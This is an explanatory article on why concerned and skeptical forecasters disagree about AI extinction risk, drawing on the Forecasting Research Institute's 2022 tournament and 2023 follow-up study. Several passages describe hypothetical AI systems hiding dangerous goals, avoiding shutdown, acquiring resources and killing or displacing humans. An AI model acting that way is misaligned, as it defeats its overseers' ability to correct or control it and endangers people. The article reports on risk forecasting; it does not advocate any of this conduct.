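# How concerned and skeptical forecasters read the same evidence about AI risk

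## Who are the concerned and skeptical forecasters?

Since 2022, researchers have several times asked well-informed people to estimate the chance that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity this century, and the answers have differed widely. In a study in April and May 2023, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" before 2100 was 25% in one group of eleven people and 0.1% in another group of eleven. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, defines an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps world output under $1 trillion a year or the population under one million for at least a million years.

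Concerned forecasters put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at roughly 10% or more, while skeptical forecasters put it below about 1%. Some people fall in between and belong to neither group.

A skeptic in this sense need not be relaxed about AI. One of the 2023 skeptics wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25% chance. In a larger tournament the year before, the typical generalist forecaster also put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. Yet when the organizers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, these forecasters gave AI the largest share. (They put nuclear weapons first on one version of the question, which had them divide $50 billion in a world that was not yet spending anything.)

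### Superforecasters and domain experts

Most of the skeptics in these studies are superforecasters. The term comes from the work of Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania who ran forecasting tournaments with US government funding. Participants predicted things like the winner of a foreign election, the price of gold, or whether protests would break out in a country, and those who did unusually well were called superforecasters. They are generalists, and nearly all of their track record is on events a year or two away.

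It is unclear how far that record carries over to AI. *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts*, a review of the research, found surprisingly few studies that directly compare skilled generalists with specialists. In the best of them, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally well. Skilled forecasters also do not always give low estimates of AI risk. A commenter on the forum post *Tetlock on low AI xrisk* noted that Samotsvety, a forecasting team with an excellent record, gives much higher estimates than the typical superforecaster.

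The organizers chose domain experts for their knowledge of AI or existential risk, regardless of their forecasting record. All eleven members of the concerned group in 2023 were domain experts, as were two of the eleven skeptics.

### The 2022 tournament

The philosopher Toby Ord published a table of his own estimates of existential risks in *The Precipice* (2020), which people cited widely, partly because few other estimates existed. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger wanted figures from a large group answering the same questions. They run the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) with Josh Rosenberg, and it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June through October 2022. Bridget Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts among the 169 participants. Thirty-two of the experts specialized in AI, and the others worked on biological, nuclear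 or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general.

Karger described the design in a long podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *#200* (2024). The organizers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from annoyance to extinction. Everyone then forecast the main risks, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, in four stages:

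1. Each person forecast alone, without seeing anyone else's numbers.
2. Superforecasters worked in teams with other superforecasters, and experts with other experts, and revised their forecasts.
3. The organizers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at what the other teams had concluded and made final changes.

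Participants had to explain their reasoning at every stage, and they wrote more than five million words.

According to the recruitment form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, applicants would compete on both accuracy and the persuasiveness of their rationales. Teammates judged persuasiveness by voting on whose comments and explanations had helped most, and the winners received cash. FRI also set money aside to pay out in 2024 and 2030 for accuracy on short-run questions, using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best by reporting what they really believe. In one common version, a forecaster who gives an event probability *p* loses (1 − *p*)² points if it happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is 70% expects to lose 0.21 points by saying so and 0.25 by exaggerating to 90%.

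Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for a question about 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback as a basic obstacle to using tournaments on this subject. The organizers instead used reciprocal scoring, in which participants also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say and earned rewards for coming close. There is some evidence that this works. In an experiment on 1,500 members of the public, those asked to predict superforecasters' answers to short-run questions were about as accurate as those paid for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no incentive. However, the tournament's headline figures are the participants' own beliefs, which carried no reward.

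These were the median forecasts for 2100. A "catastrophe" is the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts in the field | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% | about 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | about 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.5% | 0.07% | about 7 |
| Extinction from causes outside human control, such as asteroids | 0.004% | nearly the same | about 1 |
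| Catastrophe from any cause (all experts) | 20% | 9% | about 2 |
| Extinction from any cause (all experts) | 6% | 1% | 6 |

The typical AI expert here was less worried than the concerned group of 2023, so "expert" and "concerned" are not interchangeable. Experts also did not simply give higher numbers for everything. In the asteroid row, they agreed with the superforecasters on the one risk for which past events give a usable frequency.

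The two groups were also fairly close on how fast AI would improve. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, which the organizers defined by a long list of capabilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed more about the consequences. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. The two groups were about equally accurate overall on the short-run questions that have since resolved, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

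The two groups remained far apart after months of argument. In the first, private stage, the AI experts' median probability of extinction by AI was 6% and the superforecasters' was 0.5%. By the end, these had fallen to 3% and 0.38%. The gap in percentage points roughly halved, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. The superforecasters' median had moved slightly away from the experts'. Karger was reluctant to attribute even the experts' shift to persuasion, since news from outside the tournament could have caused it. Dropout makes the comparison harder still, because about half of the experts left before the end, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

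### Priors, likelihood ratios and Bayes' rule

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the journal version of the results, write that this stalemate would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians weighing evidence about the distant future. They find it less puzzling if people were trying to confirm what they already thought, on questions where nobody would face embarrassing feedback for decades. As evidence, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not the short run, and overestimated other people's long-run forecasts.

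A Bayesian is someone who revises beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false; a probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The rule then reads:

new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior is the probability a person gives the claim before seeing the evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the claim is true, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

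Suppose Ana thinks there is a 20% chance that her neighbors are back from vacation, and that evening she sees a light in their window. A light is on nine evenings in ten when they are home, and a timer turns one on three evenings in ten when they are away. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so her odds triple from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43%. Ben sees the same light and knows about the timer, but he remembers the neighbors talking about a much longer trip, so he starts at 1%, or odds of 1:99. His odds also triple, to 3:99, or about 3%.

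Ana and Ben agree completely on how strong the light is as evidence, and both have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 19 percentage points to 40. Stronger evidence would close it. For example, seeing the neighbors unload the car is thousands of times more likely if the trip is over, so it would leave both of them close to certain that it is.

A forecaster who starts at 0.1% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 333 to reach 25%. Two careful people can therefore exchange evidence honestly and still disagree widely if their priors were far apart and the evidence was modest. Bayes' rule doesn't specify where a prior should come from. Updating this way also requires both people to have taken in the evidence, and several tournament participants doubted that this had happened.

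### Complaints about the tournament

Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, wrote in *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* that discussion had mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, though it went on for nearly three months. The organizers wanted everyone to work on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and preferably more. McCluskey would have dropped most of them to concentrate on a few central matters, such as how suddenly AI might pass from human to superhuman ability. Many superforecasters saw the recent progress in AI as another round of the hype that had disappointed people before, and McCluskey could not get them to look closely enough to see why someone might disagree. McCluskey had partial success with one forecaster, who thought it a deep mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect. After McCluskey pointed to the work of the computer scientist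 Judea Pearl, the forecaster began to think the problem might be solvable, but probably had other doubts of the same kind that never came up.

The blogger Scott Alexander made a related objection, which Rosenberg and colleagues quote. He suggested that many participants may never have encountered the arguments about AI and extinction, possibly including some of the "AI experts", if those experts worked on things like robot arms. In his view, a couple of months spent discussing these arguments along with a dozen other questions would not be enough to absorb them.

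After the results came out, other participants wrote in online comments that engagement had been thin. One said that only about a third of the group had joined the discussion. Another recalled forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. McCluskey later praised one participant, Damien Laird, as more competent and diligent than most superforecasters in the tournament. One skeptical participant also complained that most of the concerned forecasters had only a surface understanding of machine learning and had never engaged with the serious criticism of their views.

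Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, conceded much of this to Rodriguez and Harris. He said some conversations were excellent and others resembled "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He pointed out that the same complaint applies to any study of busy experts, and that this one got more engagement than earlier ones. He was more troubled by who had taken part. The experts were volunteers who could spare four months, and some came from effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is common. 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. It is hard to say whether selection raised or lowered the medians, though. The most worried experts may have been too busy to join, and three superforecasters declined, telling Karger they didn't think the risks were real.

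It is also unclear how meaningful such small estimates are. FRI surveyed members of the public, and their median for extinction by AI before 2100 was 2%, between the two groups of forecasters. FRI then showed the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million. Some of the drop was due to anchoring, since several people in a later version picked the lowest figure on the list. Karger had not yet tried this on experts or superforecasters, who probably handle small probabilities better than the public does, though nobody knows by how much.

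The complaint about engagement was the easiest to test. If the camps had kept disagreeing because they were distracted or new to the subject, then a smaller group that focused only on AI, with more help finding the exact points of disagreement, should move closer to agreement. The tournament's forecasts had closed on October 31, 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT. The following spring, FRI recruited the 22 forecasters of the 2023 study to test this idea.

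## What happened when the two camps studied the same material?

FRI ran its follow-up study from April 1 to May 31, 2023, as an "adversarial collaboration". In this kind of research, opponents show they can describe each other's views fairly, and agree in advance on what evidence would move each toward the other side. Rosenberg and colleagues kept the groups small so that everyone could engage in depth. They also hoped to learn why the camps still disagreed.

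### Recruitment

All eleven skeptics had taken part in the 2022 tournament, where they put the chance of extinction by AI below 1%. The researchers picked people who had explained their forecasts well and were good to work with.

FRI began recruiting the concerned group with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that paid for the study. It then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and for generalist researchers who knew a lot about AI. It wanted good communicators whose forecasts it expected to be above 10%. Several members of the group also had strong public records on short-run forecasts, so the two camps were not simply forecasters and AI experts.

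It is a little awkward for a funder to help choose the participants, because people recommended by the same foundation may have read the same things and talked to the same people. But the referrals were partly an advantage for FRI. McCluskey had complained that no one in the 2022 tournament seemed to have substantial expertise in machine learning. If the skeptics had met only weak advocates in 2023 and hadn't changed their minds, the result would have shown very little.

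FRI chose both groups for their disagreement, so their medians are not estimates of what AI experts or superforecasters in general believe. The groups were also less uniform than the labels suggest. Two of the concerned participants gave initial forecasts below 10%, and two of the skeptics gave initial forecasts above 1%.

### Eight weeks of discussion

The skeptics began by reading *The Most Important Century*, a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, along with other material on AI risk that the foundation's staff recommended. Most of them also attended three one-hour question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and ARIA, a British government research agency.

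This extra material was for the skeptics, so the two camps did not study exactly the same things. That made the study a reasonable test of Scott Alexander's objection to the 2022 tournament. Other readers had the opposite suspicion, that the experts had spent too little time with thoughtful skeptics, and the study was a weaker test of that.

Most of the discussion took place on a private online forum, where moderators started threads on the main disagreements and stepped in a few times when people became combative. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other camp. The two had to summarize each other's views and then look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their forecasts. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these one-hour calls. The staff and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the participants made forecasts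 on a few dozen.

FRI asked for three to ten hours of work a week and paid by the hour for up to 80 hours over the whole study. The median skeptic worked 80 hours, and the median concerned participant worked 31. The skeptics had more to read, but they also spent longer on their forecasts, and they were better at meeting deadlines and answering email.

This difference makes the study a weaker test of whether engagement brings agreement, since 31 hours over eight weeks is only about four hours a week, including time spent forecasting. But if time were the main obstacle to agreement, the skeptics should have changed their forecasts a lot, and they didn't.

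### How far the forecasts moved

These are the two groups' estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| | Skeptics, start | Skeptics, end | Concerned, start | Concerned, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.10% | 0.12% | 25% | 20% |
| Mean | 0.54% | 0.46% | 28.4% | 23.4% |
| Lowest | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Highest | 3% | 2% | 65% | 55% |

(Rosenberg and colleagues give the final concerned mean as 23.8%, but the individual forecasts they list average 23.4%.)

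Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and the other five left them unchanged. Among the skeptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, one made no change, and the eleventh only corrected a typing error. The skeptics' median rose, but their mean fell, largely because the most worried skeptic went from 3% to 2%. That person ended up very close to the least worried member of the concerned group, whose forecast was 2.4%.

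Whether this counts as convergence depends partly on the measure. The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, or by about 20%. But large relative changes near zero barely affect a gap measured in percentage points. A skeptic who goes from 0.1% to 0.2% has doubled their estimate of the risk but narrowed the gap by only a tenth of a point.

An alternative is to use log odds, the logarithm of the odds. On this scale, doubling the odds is always a step of the same size. The scale also fits Bayes' rule, because a piece of evidence moves everyone who accepts the same likelihood ratio for it by the same distance.

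At the start, the concerned median was equivalent to odds of 1:3 and the skeptical median to odds of 1:999, a 333-fold difference. At the end, the odds were 1:4 and about 1:832, a 208-fold difference. The first difference is about 8.4 doublings and the second about 7.7, so by this measure the gap shrank by only about 8%.

Percentage points are more useful for deciding how much to spend on a risk, because expected loss is proportional to probability. Log odds are better for judging how much evidence it would take to bring the camps together, and the study changed that amount little.

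Even these small changes depend on very few people. In a group of eleven, the median is the sixth-highest forecast. The concerned median fell because one participant went from 25% to 20%, and the skeptical median rose because one participant went from 0.10% to 0.12%. The means use every forecast, and the gap between them, measured in percentage points, shrank by about 18%.

Some of the gap came from the strict definition of an existential catastrophe, which excluded any event that left a few million survivors. FRI also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The concerned median was 32% and the skeptical median was 1%. That factor of 32 is much smaller than the factors above, but still a very large disagreement.

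In 2024, Rosenberg and colleagues called the result "mild convergence". They were blunter in *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, a 2025 article in *Risk Analysis* that covers two studies. According to the abstract on the Wharton School's page for Philip Tetlock, neither group changed its long-term risk estimates, although the two came closer on questions about later centuries. They also call for research on whether the findings hold for other experts and subjects. Each camp had only 11 people in 2023, so this uncertainty is a real limitation.

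### Why people changed their forecasts

GPT-4 had come out in March 2023, and governments and the public were starting to react to it while the study was running. Participants explained their changes in writing, and the six concerned people who lowered their forecasts gave these reasons:

| Start | End | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 55% | AI might take over without humans going extinct right away, or at all |
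| 60% | 30% | Growing public concern made it more likely that people would coordinate and slow AI down |
| 25% | 20% | Relevant people were taking the risk more seriously than expected |
| 22.9% | 17.5% | The record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than expected |
| 21% | 18% | Meaningful regulation in the US and EU now seemed somewhat likely |
| 4% | 2.4% | None given |

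Three of the six cited society's reaction to AI. These three account for 38 of the 55 percentage points by which the group's forecasts fell, and one person accounts for 30. One of the three also shifted the median by moving from 25% to 20%. Only the person who started at 65% explicitly credited the forum discussions.

The effects of news and discussion can't be completely separated. The participant who went from 21% to 18% hadn't really included regulation in the original forecast, and lowered it after thinking more about how society would respond. Skeptics often argued that people would react to danger, so talking to them may have contributed to the change. The study had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without joining the discussions, so the only way to check is to read what participants wrote.

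The skeptics' reasons were more varied. One raised their forecast from 0.4% to 1.1% after becoming more worried about a period in which AI systems would be gaining control over humans without yet being clearly superior. Another lowered theirs from 0.2% to 0.1% after admitting they had "hedged up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%. A third cut their forecast to a very low number, then doubled it because most other people's were higher, but it still ended below where it started.

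Discussion most clearly moved one skeptic, but the change didn't last. This person raised a forecast after talking about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all find it useful to gain resources and avoid being shut down. After the study formally ended, the skeptic lowered the forecast to below its starting point, now thinking that regulation was likely to restrict the open-source work behind much of the recent progress and that AI might stagnate as a result.

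On a call, one skeptic estimated that there was perhaps a 50% chance that events in the next seven years would change their forecast, and that any change would almost certainly be upward. But a forecast should already equal the average of the forecasts a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, so someone who expects their forecast to rise on average should raise it now. After noticing this inconsistency, the skeptic raised the forecast a hundredfold, to one in a million. This was the largest genuine change of mind in the study on the log-odds scale, though it amounted to only about 0.0001 percentage points.

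Some of the same events affected both camps. In the spring of 2023, leading AI researchers publicly warned that the technology might be extremely dangerous. The concerned participant who went from 60% to 30% saw a public statement by leading figures as a sign that people might act in time. One skeptic raised a forecast partly because Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and others who had helped develop the technology thought it was risky. These two forecasters moved closer together, but neither adopted the other's view. The prospect of regulation lowered forecasts in both camps.

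This may explain why two months of discussion achieved so little. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that participants started with different priors and got little new evidence about the future of AI from talking and reading comments. The skeptics had already spent months on the subject in 2022. An argument someone has already weighed has a likelihood ratio close to 1 when it comes up again, however well the speaker puts it.

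Most adversarial collaborations produce new data, because the opponents design and run a study together. For *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (2025), Isch, Clark and Tetlock surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed such projects. About 34% reported that they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. So even new data often fails to settle a dispute. The forecasters in FRI's study had no such data, and most of their cruxes won't be resolved until 2030.

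### Could each side explain the other's view?

At the end of the study, FRI asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The researchers then compared the arguments each camp gave for its own view with the ones the other camp gave for that view.

The answers matched fairly well. Both camps listed these arguments for low risk:

- Many separate things would have to go wrong for humanity to go extinct.
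- It is very hard to kill everyone.
- The case for AI risk is mostly theoretical, with little evidence from the real world.

Both camps also recognized the main arguments for high risk. These were that AI was improving quickly, that no one knew how to make sure very capable systems would do what people wanted, that commercial and political competition would discourage caution, and that past events were a poor guide to something so new. One skeptic, whom FRI calls Blake, wrote in the voice of an irritated opponent and complained about the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

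The two groups differed on some of the arguments for concern. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the skeptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. Only one concerned participant seems to have given this argument in the survey, though others made it during the study. The skeptics were also much more likely to name precaution, the idea that people should guard against terrible outcomes even if they are unlikely, as one of the best arguments for concern. Precaution is a good reason to worry about a 0.1% risk but is hardly needed by someone who thinks the risk is 25%.

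This was a fairly easy test. The researchers judged the similarity themselves, and they compared the groups' combined answers, which could look good even if some individuals had understood very little. Forecasters could also list someone's arguments without seeing how they lead to that person's forecast.

A call between Blake and Wesley, a concerned participant, shows the difference. Wesley asked whether Blake thought AI far more capable than humans would turn out fine, or that it wouldn't arrive this century. Blake didn't rule out either possibility. Blake later said that current safeguards didn't look sufficient and that people might not invent better ones in time. Wesley agreed, but replied, "I just don't get one-in-a-thousand out of that." Blake conceded that the comments might seem inconsistent with the forecast. At the end of the call, the moderator was still unsure what the confusion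 was.

FRI asked participants how satisfied they were with the other group, but didn't ask directly whether their opponents had understood them. Seven of the eleven skeptics were satisfied and one was dissatisfied. In the concerned group, six were satisfied and three were dissatisfied. Some participants commented that the other side had misunderstood their arguments or gotten facts wrong.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe their evidence against poor engagement and misunderstanding as explanations for the disagreement as "moderate" in one part of their report and "strong" in the conclusion. "Moderate" seems right. The study makes it hard to believe that these skeptics were unworried only because they had never heard the arguments, but some deeper misunderstanding could have remained after 80 hours of work.

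*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about the subject may make people worry, or people who are already worried may have more reason to read about it. A survey taken at one point in time can't separate the two explanations. The skeptics of 2023 are a more direct test, though a small one, since they did the reading and their median forecast barely changed.

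Another commenter on FRI's summary thought this counted against the concerned camp. The commenter wrote that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one that can't persuade smart people with a good predictive record probably isn't an exception. The commenter would have seen the result quite differently if the superforecasters had all gone up to 1% or 2%.

This is a reasonable point, but it relies heavily on a record of forecasting events a year or two away. The skeptics' arguments also did little to change the views of the concerned group, several of whose members were good forecasters themselves.

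## Why did understanding each other not bring agreement?

Much of the disagreement in the 2023 study went beyond AI. Rosenberg and colleagues noticed that the two camps judged any unusual claim about the future differently. The camps compared AI with different past events and disagreed on how far to trust an argument that nobody can test yet. A forecaster can therefore repeat an opponent's argument accurately and still think it is the wrong kind of argument to base a forecast on.

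### Chains of failures and chains of successes

Many of the skeptics thought extinction would require a long chain of events. Someone would have to build AI far more capable than people, the AI would have to acquire a goal that led it to kill everyone, people would have to fail to stop it, and it would then have to reach the last survivors. Three skeptics named this as their main disagreement with the concerned forecasters.

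Concerned forecasters tended to think that survival requires many things to go right. One of them, whom FRI calls Teshi, labeled the skeptics' approach "default-success" and the concerned approach "default-failure".

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose two forecasters both assume that AI far more capable than people will arrive this century. The skeptic counts three safeguards: the AI probably won't have a goal that involves killing everyone, people will probably stop it if it does, and some people will probably survive even if nobody stops it. She gives each safeguard a 10% chance of failing. Extinction requires all three to fail:

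0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%

The concerned forecaster counts three things that must go right: researchers find a reliable way to control such systems, every leading developer uses it, and it keeps working as the systems improve. He also gives each a 10% chance of failing, but he thinks a single failure is enough to cause extinction:

1 − (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.271, or about 27%

These results are close to the camps' initial medians of 0.1% and 25%, even though both forecasters gave every step the same chance of going wrong. The results differ because the skeptic expects another safeguard to hold after something fails, while the concerned forecaster thinks there isn't one.

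The chances of extinction and survival must add up to 100%, so anyone who did both calculations completely would get the same answer from each. But both are easy to get wrong. The skeptic's multiplication is valid only if each figure is the chance that a safeguard fails *given that the earlier ones have failed*. An AI that is clever enough to hide a dangerous goal may also be good at avoiding shutdown and at killing people. If the last two safeguards each fail half the time once the earlier ones have failed, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5%. The concerned forecaster has assumed that every failure is fatal. If people recover from four failures out of five, his risk falls to about 5%. With both corrections, the two forecasts differ by a factor of about two instead of 271.

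The real participants also argued about individual steps, especially what goals an advanced AI would have. Skeptics thought that only a small fraction of the many possible goals would require human extinction. Blake, the skeptic from the call with Wesley, pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to kill every cockroach on Earth. Other skeptics argued that deception and violence have disadvantages for the AI too, and that a system trained on human data would probably absorb human values.

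The concerned camp replied that an AI wouldn't need to hate people to harm them. It might use up energy and materials that people need to live, or get rid of people because they could interfere. One concerned participant expected that somebody would eventually build a system with an unlimited goal, and that safer systems would be too restricted to stop it.

### Which past events are relevant?

Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. For example, to estimate the chance that a start-up will survive five years, they might start with the share of similar start-ups that did.

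The skeptics mostly compared AI with earlier technologies. These usually took longer to develop than enthusiasts expected, and then longer again to spread through the economy. People also tend to keep using old technologies that were predicted to disappear, because they are attached to them or still find them useful. One skeptic argued in 2023 that any technology that would be widely available by 2030 should already have a growing consumer market. Blake also mentioned Y2K, the computer bug that some people expected to cause chaos on January 1, 2000. On this view, people have forecast many technological disasters and upheavals, and very few happened when predicted.

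The concerned forecasters compared advanced AI with the arrival of a more intelligent species. After humans reached new continents, large mammals died out on most of them. Humans rarely set out to exterminate these animals, but were much more capable than them and wanted the same land and food.

Neither comparison is very close. Earlier technologies couldn't make plans of their own, and mammoths didn't design humans or choose how to train them. Wesley thought this uncertainty was a reason to avoid extreme forecasts, since different reference classes suggest different priors.

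Some arithmetic supports Wesley. Suppose the history of technology suggests a 0.1% risk and the history of species suggests 30%. A forecaster who gives technology a 90% chance of being the right comparison, and species a 10% chance, should estimate 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%, or about 3.1%. Even a 1% chance for species would bring the estimate to about 0.4%. To stay near 0.1%, the forecaster has to dismiss the comparison with species almost completely.

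A skeptic could reply that it is easy to think of frightening comparisons. Someone who gave 10% weight to every one of them would predict many catastrophes, most of which wouldn't happen. Whether the comparison with species deserves 10% or 0.1% is a matter of judgment, and the forecasters had no agreed way to decide it.

### How far can theory be trusted?

The skeptics were wary of reasoning about events that nobody had observed. Blake told Wesley that theories usually fail in reality unless they have a firm basis in something like mathematics. Another skeptic, Gus, had spent enough time on thought experiments in college to distrust them. Blake also quoted a researcher who worries about AI risk but admits that no one could check the arguments by observation or mathematical proof. A concerned participant, summarizing the skeptics' case, added that such arguments often rely on vague words like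 "intelligence" and have often been wrong.

Wesley didn't accept that the case was long or complicated. In his view, people were trying to build something powerful enough to kill everyone if it wanted to, they seemed to be making progress, and they didn't know how to control what it would want. Many skeptics would have taken a real demonstration of dangerous behavior seriously. They weren't asking to wait for an extinction, which would be evidence that came too late.

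Both camps agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was the claim that humans will die out within a few decades, because humans have existed for hundreds of thousands of years. Concerned forecasters thought it was the claim that humans will go on living safely alongside something much smarter than they are. Each camp therefore expected the other to supply most of the evidence.

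Rosenberg and colleagues write that the two groups often talked past each other as a result. Concerned readers who want a point-by-point refutation of the case for AI risk mostly find skeptics repeating that the distant future is hard to predict. Skeptical readers who want to know exactly how an AI would kill everyone don't always get an answer.

### What both camps expected

Despite their different headline numbers, the two camps agreed that "powerful AI" would probably arrive by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. The study defined powerful AI as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains.

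They also gave similar chances that AI would do severe harm within a thousand years. FRI counted extinction, the loss of half the population, or a fall in average human well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. These are the median estimates for when AI would first cause one of these outcomes:

| Period | Skeptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
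| At any time before 3023 | 30% | 40% |

(The skeptics' figures for the three periods add up to about 40%, not 30%, because medians of separate answers don't have to add up.)

The camps disagreed about more than timing. The table combines extinction with outcomes that people could recover from, which the skeptics thought were much more likely. The median concerned forecaster gave a 12% chance that an AI would intentionally cause extinction before 2100, and the median skeptic gave 0.02%. Yet the skeptics gave a slightly higher chance than the concerned camp, 4% against 2%, that people would misuse AI in a way that caused a large drop in well-being. The skeptics mainly doubted that AI would kill everyone soon, and they weren't especially optimistic about it otherwise.

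FRI also asked when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over them as humans had over other species in 2023. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics. Three of the eleven skeptics answered "never". Some participants didn't think such a change would necessarily be bad.

The skeptics' date is surprising, since they expected powerful AI by 2100. To find out what they thought would happen in the centuries between, FRI analyzed their written reasons and called three of them. They gave several explanations:

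- Some important tasks might still need people even if AI could do more than 95% of cognitive work. The skeptics compared this with self-driving cars, which had trouble with rare situations long after they could handle ordinary roads.
- Physical skills might lag far behind mental ones, and an AI would need them to gain control of resources.
- AI might run out of useful training data. Two skeptics said they would change their views if AI could learn from sensory data in the way people do.
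- People might not use powerful AI widely, because of its cost or because they decided not to. The skeptics' median for this outcome was about 20%, compared with 4% among the concerned.

Many skeptics imagined AI remaining a tool like the internet, or staying under the control of people and other AI systems. Others expected humans and AI to merge gradually, or civilization to collapse and then recover. The camps' economic forecasts also differed widely. The median probability of world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2070 was 43% among concerned participants and 2% among skeptics. The highest skeptical forecast, 11%, was below the lowest concerned forecast, 15%.

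A survey after the 2022 tournament roughly shows how much of the gap comes from timing. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with FRI, reports what participants said when they assumed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived by 2070. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labor, or that transformed the world to a similar degree.

| Median chance of extinction | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
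|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption about AGI | 0.225% | 2% | about 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | about 2 |

The groups' forecasts were closer when they assumed AGI would arrive early, and closer still when they allowed another century. But superforecasters gave only a 1% chance of extinction within 30 years of AGI, so they must also have disagreed with the experts about what AGI would do. The comparison is imperfect because only about 20 AI experts answered, and the questions about AGI didn't define extinction, which the tournament had defined carefully.

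All these forecasts are speculative, as participants in both camps emphasized. Nobody has a track record over a century, let alone a thousand years.

### Agreement that the risk is serious

Many skeptics found even their own estimates alarmingly high. One called the risk "low at a glance but far too high considering the stakes". Blake put scare quotes around "risk-concerned" as a name for the other camp, because Blake was concerned too. Their concern makes sense, because in a population of 8 billion, the skeptics' final median of 0.12% amounts to nearly 10 million expected deaths, not counting future generations.

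The experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had similar priorities. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an extra $10,000 and of the working time of 100 new researchers. The superforecasters put nuclear weapons first only when dividing $50 billion from scratch, and only in the survey after the tournament. Hadshar suggests they may have thought that AI deserved less total funding than nuclear risk but was more underfunded at the time.

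Someone who thinks the risk is 0.1% and someone who thinks it is 20% can both support more safety research, because it is cheap compared with the possible loss. But they are less likely to agree on something very expensive, such as stopping AI development for decades.

### Do skeptics lack the background?

Another possible explanation is that skeptics don't know enough about AI safety. Severin Field tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* by emailing a survey to 1,090 people, mainly researchers who had published on machine learning. About 10% (111 people) responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were AI safety researchers.

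Many respondents were unfamiliar with AI safety terms. For example, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Field nevertheless suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from real disagreement.

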